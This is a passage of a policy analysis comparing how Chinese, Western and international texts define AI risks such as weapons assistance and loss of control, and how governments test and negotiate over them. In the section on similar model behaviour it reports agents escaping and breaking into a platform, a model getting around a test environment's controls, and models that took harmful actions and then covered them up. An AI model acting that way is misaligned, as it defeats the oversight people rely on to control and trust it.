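The governments at Bletchley named biotechnology as a field of special concern but did not mention weapons, so their wording covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers issued a more specific statement, which described the danger as a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, counts 27 nations and the EU as signatories of the statement. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

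Two months before Seoul, the IDAIS scientists set a red line in Beijing that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The line covers a government's weapons scientists as well as terrorists, because "actors" has no qualifier. But it covers only help with design, and someone can buy, steal or produce a weapon without designing one.

The scientists added that AI systems should not "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". Only states can join those treaties, so the scientists probably meant that AI should not help anyone do what the treaties forbid. The statement would then cover the production and stockpiling of biological and chemical weapons as well as their design, but only the design of nuclear weapons.

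In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce what "non-experts" need in order to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This warning covers far more stages than the first half of the Beijing line, but fewer people. In version 2.0's entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", TC260 identified these people as extremists and terrorists, according to the English that Jiang quotes, and added manufacturing to the stages.

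The EU's code of practice covers both beginners and experts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the code, describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. A beginner who becomes able to make a known weapon would meet the first condition, and an expert who makes a deadlier one would meet the second.

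Catastrophic risk under California's 2025 law includes a model giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 victims, but the governor later negotiated amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

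| Text | Weapons | Stages | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | None named | None named | Nobody named |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction | Design; for biological and chemical weapons, probably whatever the treaties ban | Any actor |
| TC260 version 1.0, 2024 | Nuclear, biological, chemical; missiles | Design to use | Non-experts |
| TC260 version 2.0, 2025 | Nuclear, biological, chemical; missiles | Acquiring knowledge to use | Extremists and terrorists |
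| EU code of practice, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Design to use | Malicious actors |
| California law, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Creation or release | Anyone, except in lawful federal activity |
| Google DeepMind version 2.0, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Development to attack | Actors with few resources |

Only TC260 names missiles. It put them in an entry on dual-use items, the Chinese export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. China's export-control rules have long treated missile technology as a separate category. Western statements instead list radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material.

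The statements agree most clearly on biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons appear in most of the texts, but some Western developers doubt that AI changes the nuclear risk much. METR leaves nuclear weapons out of its sample threshold because the hardest step is obtaining nuclear material, which a model can't supply. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks but has no nuclear category.

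The texts differ most on whether the restrictions apply to national governments. As written, the scientists' Beijing line would bar an American or Chinese government laboratory from using AI to design its own nuclear warheads. Neither government has accepted such a limit. California exempts lawful activity by the federal government, and TC260's version 2.0 is about terrorists. On this point, the two countries' official texts are closer to each other than either is to the Beijing line.

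Chinese scholars also focus on non-state actors. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published a collection of essays on how terrorist groups and criminal organisations might misuse frontier AI, after discussing the subject with the Brookings Institution in Munich. One essay is about whether China and the United States could contain the danger together.

### How much help is too much

"Substantially increase the ability" refers to how much more a given person can do with the model, while "lower the barrier" refers to how little skill or money a person needs to succeed at all.

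Suppose a model is very good at theoretical chemistry but bad at explaining it. With its help, a team of trained specialists' chance of designing a new chemical weapon rises from 20% to 60%. A beginner has almost no chance with or without the model, because its answers make sense only to someone who could already do most of the work.

This model crosses the Beijing line because it has tripled the specialists' ability to design a weapon. TC260's 2024 warning does not cover it, since non-experts still need as much knowledge as before. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold covers significant help to a "low-resourced actor", so it applies only if the specialists have few resources. Under the EU code, the answer depends on whether the new weapon would do more damage than existing ones.

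A model with the opposite strengths would reverse most of these results. If it taught specialists nothing new but could guide a beginner through producing a weapon designed decades ago, both TC260's warning and the EU code would cover it. The first half of the Beijing line would not apply, because the beginner would not be designing anything. California's law might not apply either, because it excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form. A developer could argue that the model had only repeated a textbook, and a prosecutor could answer that the model had also corrected the beginner's mistakes, which a textbook cannot do.

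None of the words for size help much. If a model raises a beginner's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the tenfold increase sounds substantial, but 999 beginners out of 1,000 would still fail. If 1,000 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 1, which may be the figure that matters for a weapon that can kill thousands. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly objects that the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but gives regulators no number they could enforce consistently.

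Developers also have to decide what baseline to compare a model with. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves. Google DeepMind said it might relax its recommendations for a model no more capable than others already in wide use, provided those had not contributed to severe harm. When the baseline moves in this way, each new model can seem to add little danger compared with the last, even as the models together make weapons much easier to build. TC260 and IDAIS did not specify a baseline.

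### What the weapons treaties add

China, the United States, Britain and every EU member have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which each ban an entire class of weapon. A red line against AI help with these weapons therefore extends a prohibition that both sides already accept, whereas no treaty prohibits software from copying itself or deceiving its developers.

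The treaties also offer a way to deal with knowledge that has good and bad uses, since both define what they ban largely by its purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This rule is harder to apply to an AI model, which may give the same answer to a medical student and a poisoner, because the developer often can't see the user's purpose.

The chemical convention is stricter than the biological one on assistance. Its parties may not help "anyone", in any way, to do what it forbids. The equivalent clause in the biological convention mentions helping states and international organisations, though each party must also stop people on its own territory from making such weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 with China voting in favour, closed much of this gap by forbidding states to support non-state actors who seek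 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, including missiles. TC260's list of weapons closely matches the resolution's, and version 2.0 warns that AI could undermine "existing control regimes".

These duties fall on states, and the diplomats who wrote them did not have chatbots in mind. The treaties do not settle whether a government breaches them if a company under its jurisdiction releases a model that later helps a terrorist. They also do not specify how much a model may explain. The treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons is no substitute for a ban, because it lets China, the United States and three other countries keep theirs.

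Chemical weapons are also a better subject for agreement than biological weapons because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to its members, while the biological convention has no inspectorate. The OPCW has held a workshop on AI and chemical safety in which China took a leading part. China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, then highlighted the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, it was apparently the first policy document directly from the central government to do so.

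The white paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention AI. The newsletter suggests that Beijing may simply have wanted to draw attention to its role in the OPCW workshop, and notes that Chinese government bodies have raised AI's nuclear and biological dangers elsewhere. In September 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks involving AI and biology.

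### How each side tests for it

Testing the danger directly would mean helping people build weapons, so evaluators use substitutes, such as exam questions on hazardous biology, attempts to get past a model's refusals, and laboratory trials in which volunteers do harmless tasks that require similar skills.

Western developers have mostly responded to the resulting uncertainty with caution. METR notes that the makers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all added safeguards and treated their models as if they might have reached the threshold for biological risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that by 2026 several laboratories had restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

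METR's template turns this caution into a rule. Its threshold is expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. For biology, a developer presumes a new model has reached the threshold if it scores about as well as those three on the relevant tests, unless better evidence shows otherwise. The developer must then check the identity of users who want advanced chemistry or biology help, monitor for misuse, and show that thousands of hours of attempts have found no universal way around the safeguards.

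The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, now in version 2.0. It sets out six stages for developers, from identifying risks to governing them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion document from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. It explains that yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures, and it lists specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The list omits nuclear weapons and missiles, both of which TC260 names.

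The laboratory tested models against the earlier version and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none had crossed a red line on any of the seven risks examined. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. Many combined extensive dual-use knowledge with inadequate safeguards.

Chinese and Western evaluators both said they could not exclude the danger, but they labelled this uncertainty differently. Several Western companies responded by acting as if their models had reached a serious threshold, while evaluators in Shanghai placed most models in a possible early-warning (yellow) zone. The two systems could therefore grade the same model differently on the same evidence, although the yellow zone also calls for tighter safeguards.

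The Shanghai results are also old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026 for five areas of risk, but left out biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory's 2025 report gives little evidence about the risk of such weapons from the models that people use now.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

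Whether a model crosses the Beijing line depends on its refusals as well as its knowledge. A hosted model that knows a great deal about weapons but reliably refuses to share it does not increase anyone's ability to design them. If the developer publishes the model's weights and somebody removes the refusals, the same model does increase that ability. Its knowledge has not changed, so a test of knowledge alone can't show whether it has crossed the line.

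TC260 addressed open-weight models in version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". In response, it proposed strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it does miss the second risk, because criminals can deliberately retrain a model that has no security flaws.

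TC260 proposed two other measures against weapons assistance in version 1.0. It wanted providers to trace how people use their AI systems, in order to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, although providers cannot trace people who run a downloaded copy offline. It also wanted developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and it repeated this in version 2.0.

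Filtering training data is much better suited to open models, because a user can't unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. METR's template also recommends filtering chemical and biological data, citing research on filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. This is one of the few places where a Chinese committee and a Western evaluator propose the same remedy. TC260 identified a weakness in this approach in version 2.0, where it warns about systems that retrieve outside documents while answering. A model with no knowledge of weapons could still explain a paper it found online or a user supplied.

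The template and the Chinese companion framework differ on releasing model weights. Under METR's template, a developer would not publish the weights of any model that had reached the chemical and biological threshold. Tse and colleagues instead ask developers of open-weight models to begin evaluations at lower levels of capability than they would for a closed model, which leaves a wider margin of safety. They say that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

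Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. If they are right, TC260's focus on non-experts and Google DeepMind's focus on low-resourced actors would be misplaced, at least at first. However, Tse and colleagues add that a single modified copy can spread to many users, who would need far less skill than the person who made it.

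There are still serious arguments for publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and countries without large AI companies can build on it. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also allows the company to recommend less security if the benefits of open release outweigh the dangers.

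Beijing has so far favored open release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials were willing to accept the risks when Chinese developers openly released DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, made by Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), was only a few months behind the best American systems in ability but much further behind in safety.

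Z.AI has since become more careful, at least in its published statements. It co-wrote the November 2026 framework with Concordia AI, which had reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in its newsletter that September. In the October newsletter, Concordia AI wrote that new Chinese export controls on AI were "not the end of open weight".

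## Why has the wording grown similar, and does it reflect shared belief?

Copying is the best-documented reason why Chinese and Western statements sound alike. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the company safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but seven months later 17 Chinese companies signed a similar set at home. Two other reasons are that developers in both countries have seen their models do the same alarming things, and that China has diplomatic and commercial incentives to sound careful about AI. Similar wording doesn't establish shared belief, and the actions of governments and companies are better evidence of what they believe.

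### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) from the UK and South Korean governments. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek are among the signatories of the Chinese text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which is also voluntary. The alliance works closely with the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

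| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Give clear information on "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations" |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Inside and outside the company, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts before each release or update; priority to general reasoning and to fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
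| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk; in the extreme, no development or deployment | "Realistic safety risk baselines"; no promise to stop |

The clauses on public information are nearly the same, except that the Chinese companies did not promise to say what their models are unsuitable for. The clauses on red-teaming share a method but differ in what the testers look for. The clauses on limits are mostly different, because a company that exceeds its own "baseline" has not promised any particular response.

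Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concludes that Seoul "directly inspired" the Chinese text. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that, after the signing, CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and tests by 15 March 2025 and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The organisers evidently knew the Western policies well, so they probably left out a stopping rule on purpose.

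In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi help to lead, published a revised version as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). In 2024 the companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The 2025 text drops this phrase and adds a promise to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景). The revision therefore brought the wording on misuse closer to Western texts and the wording on loss of control further from them.

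### Shared authors and readers

Yao, Xue and Zeng connect many of the other texts. Yao and Xue signed IDAIS statements and co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article on extreme risks. Xue also advises China's cabinet, the State Council. Zeng signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI policy.

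One of the most important phrases was already in use in China, so such people did not have to bring it home from the West. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that an advisory body under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, called in 2021 for AI to be "always under human control". That was two years before Bletchley and before China's Global AI Governance Initiative used the phrase.

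IDAIS statements have also reached people who explain TC260's work. Researchers at a national laboratory in Beijing wrote a commentary on version 1.0 of the framework for a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. According to Concordia AI, they quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from the IDAIS meeting in Venice. But they wrote after the framework came out, so this doesn't show that TC260 had used the scientists' wording.

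Ordinary readers in China see Western arguments too. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is based on 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays about advanced AI. The most widely covered were "AI 2027", a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described, and many summarised the risks faithfully.

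They were less faithful about China. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Such cuts make the ideas easier to accept and agreement look greater than it is, because Chinese readers don't see the part they would be most likely to reject.

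The essays can't explain much of the official wording. Three of the four appeared after TC260 had published version 1.0, and state-affiliated organisations took little notice of any of them. The essays may have had more influence on developers.

### Similar behaviour in Chinese and American models

Shared evidence came too late to explain the wording of the first Chinese framework, because TC260 warned about self-replication in September 2024, three months before Fudan's experiments on it.

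Recent incidents are a much better explanation for the wording of 2026. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 published version 3.0, which has new passages on agents, in September.

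Chinese researchers had been finding similar behaviour for some time. In March 2025 a team that included Xu Wei of Tsinghua ran 14,400 simulations in which models from 12 leading families or versions had to make decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and that models with stronger reasoning were often more likely to deceive.

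Chinese and Western evaluators also share some tools. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British institute's testing software, Inspect, for its 2025 evaluations. Laboratories that use the same software can easily end up with the same categories, so some apparently independent confirmation is also borrowed.

People can see the same capabilities and draw different lessons from them. On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen wanted stronger AI 安全 (safety or security), but the danger he described was a rival's model working as intended.

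### What China gains from sounding careful

China's leaders want a larger part in writing the rules for AI. The day before Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the organization a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology.

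Chinese companies already have many foreign users to reassure. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A business that builds on a free Chinese model has to trust a developer it may never deal with, and a public safety promise is easy for that developer to make.

CnAISDA shows how hard it is to separate this strategy from real concern. It launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, after several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently competed for the role. The network consists of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with £50 million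 a year and more than 100 staff.

The association's texts also differ slightly between languages. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of its founding document proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese version proposes to give early warning (进行预警) and mentions no thresholds. In the 2025 commitments, the English version refers to earning the trust of the "international community", while the Chinese version refers to 社会信任, the trust of society.

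Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, but that the experts involved are genuinely worried. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Both motives can exist in one organisation, and its documents would look much the same whichever motive was behind them.

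CnAISDA has since done, or at least presented, some more technical work. At a closed meeting it organised in July 2026, Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on automated safety evaluation and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking. This account comes from one of the meeting's hosts, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

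### The case that the convergence is imagined

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western readers were partly imagining the convergence. In his view, they see "safety" in an English translation and assume it means what they would mean by it, while the Chinese term, 安全, still refers first to the party's political security.

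Colville's main example is the Chinese company pledge. Ten of its 17 signatories also contributed to the standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. An organisation that helped draft the standards also co-wrote a set of sample questions, which treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. So when the same companies promise "red-teaming", they may mean testing whether a chatbot will make politically unacceptable statements about topics such as Taiwan.

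A developer must register a model with the CAC, China's internet regulator, to launch it legally. Colville writes that the model must meet these CAC standards before it can be registered.

Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added government-sponsored initiatives.

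The chatbot answers show that Chinese companies censor their models, which Singer had not denied. The same companies could still be addressing other dangers, since a developer can test for both political content and bioweapons. Colville's evidence about the standards is much stronger because it concerns which meaning of 安全 can be grounds for delaying a product. TC260's deleted passage on chemical and biological weapons also fits Colville's argument.

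### The reply that 安全 has widened

Sheehan and Singer concede much of this and expect political content to remain the main focus of China's binding AI rules. They reply that officials have added other concerns, and that version 2.0 of TC260's framework, published two months after Colville's article, covers weapons and loss of control in more depth than before.

They also think TC260 wrote it mainly for readers in China. It came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. At the UN General Assembly a week later, China instead promoted a vague plan for spreading AI through the economy. But TC260 also supplied an English translation and described version 1.0 as a way to promote consensus among governments, which is some evidence that it had foreign readers in mind too.

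The word's meaning had begun to widen before that. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, which sets policy for about five years, called for a system to oversee AI 安全, which it grouped with biological security and natural disasters. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* notes that the official English translation used "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security".

But the meaning of 安全 has widened in more than one direction. An essay from a think tank close to China's security services, summarised by Concordia AI, recommends preventing the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, but also lists slower development than other countries among AI's risks to national security. Someone who uses 安全 in this sense can argue for both restraint and faster development.

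Specialists were still divided after Xi's 2026 speech. In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, but Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, because leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks and Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu linked the shift to Chinese models approaching the frontier and to the need to impress foreign markets, and left open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, thought China was addressing developing countries and that Washington was hardly the intended audience.

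Schaefer made a prediction that observers can check: more testing of models' capabilities before release, and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

### Are the words used at home?

Conduct is easier to observe than motives. If a government means its warnings, they should appear in texts for its own officials and companies as well as in those for foreigners. They should eventually affect rules, budgets, testing or company practice, and they should persist when circumstances change.

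China does well on the first test for loss of control. Its strongest wording is in TC260's frameworks, which are mainly for domestic use, while the Action Plan it promotes abroad never uses 失控 (loss of control). If the language were only for show, one would expect the strongest wording in documents meant for foreign readers. In February 2025 the Politburo also discussed AI as a public security issue, alongside food safety and disaster prevention. China does worse on thresholds, which CnAISDA presented only to English readers.

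The EU passes too, because its code of practice gives developers the definition of loss of control directly. The American federal government's record is weaker. It endorsed Bletchley's broad concerns in 2023, but its executive order of June 2026 deals mainly with cyber capabilities, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The test reveals little about Western companies, because they publish the same English policies for customers, regulators and foreigners.

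### Do they reach rules, budgets and testing?

The Chinese guidelines on agents from May 2026 come closest to turning the warning into a rule. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. TC260's draft plan for AI safety standards, from January 2025, also proposed work on loss of control. Nine months later, the standards from the plan that had taken effect covered labelling AI-generated content.

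Official testing has been similarly modest. In July 2026, the authorities were building a safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT also runs assessments, but it invites companies to register for them (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

Company practice is the weakest part of China's record. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The figure is a little unfair because many of the models predate the pledge, a total of 857 must include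 plenty of minor versions, and companies may have tested privately. The pledge requires testing before release but doesn't clearly require companies to publish the results. Even so, outsiders can't confirm that most of this testing took place.

Western companies have also broken promises. AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments as "patchy" worldwide in 2025, and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its grades still suggest that signing commitments does not guarantee good safety practice, since xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had signed the Chinese ones.

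Among Western governments, the EU, California and New York have binding laws on frontier AI. Washington relies mostly on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can't block a release. Washington still has more testing experience than Beijing. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment. Asia Society concludes that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

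The US government has used binding powers at least once, when it invoked export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because adversaries might get around the model's safeguards. This was a security measure in the narrow sense, similar to what sceptics say China means by 安全.

### Have they survived a change in circumstances?

The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 gave China a reason to talk less about danger. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as swinging between control and growth as leaders reassess the economy and their technological position. After R1, leaders pushed hard for growth, yet TC260 made its warning about loss of control more prominent that September, and Xi took up the term the next year. The company commitments, however, dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements" at the height of the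 enthusiasm. China has not yet faced the harder test of holding back a successful model because of what it might do.

The United States changed course much more sharply. After President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, but kept many of its functions. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. That same month, Trump's executive order gave CAISI a part in a new classified testing process. Federal testing has therefore continued even though the administration has abandoned much of the language that first justified it. China has so far made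 more progress on the language than on testing.

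## What happened when governments tried to agree on common wording?

China and the United States have both accepted several texts on AI since the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which was only a political pledge. They did not name self-replication, strategic deception or AI help with weapons as dangers in any of them. Other governments named all three in a statement in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign it.

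### The summits and the UN

The ministers in Seoul, from 27 countries and the EU, warned of chemical and biological weapons and also of models that evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying themselves "without explicit human approval or permission". Two months earlier, the IDAIS scientists in Beijing had written "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers' version is less strict because it does not require human assistance. Officials may have borrowed the phrase, or both groups may have arrived at it separately. Either way, the Chinese government did not join an international statement whose wording was very close to what prominent Chinese scientists had signed.

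The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China drafted the July one, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, which was easier because both drafts left out military AI and neither dealt with people losing control of a system. The American text asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which is the closest either resolution comes to a prohibition.

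At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and about 60 other countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories praised the work done at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not describe any frontier risk. Britain complained that the text did too little to address national security. Vice President Vance objected to regulation in general, so a stronger text on risk might have persuaded Britain but not the United States.

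China, the United States, Britain and more than 80 other countries endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary measures to achieve it. The word "frontier" did appear in separate company commitments made there, but those were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

| Text | China | United States | Frontier risks named |
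|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution drafted by the US, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Weapons, deception, self-replication |
| UN resolution drafted by China, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | None |

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on more exact wording when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which applies to one specific decision. Both governments published the statement in their own accounts of the meeting.

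The Lima wording on human control of nuclear decisions does not cover the information on which those decisions are based. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike because of it, a human would still have controlled the decision under that wording. American nuclear policy since 2022 is broader, and keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

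Agreeing to the sentence also required little of either government. There is no sign that either wanted to let a machine launch its warheads, no company had to change a product, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

### The talks of 2026

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side on AI, then spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from rogue actors. Chinese and American concerns about weapons overlap most on this point, but four months later such protocols were still only a possibility. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports Bessent saying that future discussions "could" cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state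 actors.

Chinese and American officials discussed AI again in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. (Diplomats had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.) The American side proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, which became part of the summit's outcome.

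The two governments announced that outcome separately. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
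| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The passages are almost identical apart from the name of the technology and one preposition, so officials evidently negotiated them together but did not agree on what to call the technology.

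### Did China agree to say "super intelligence"?

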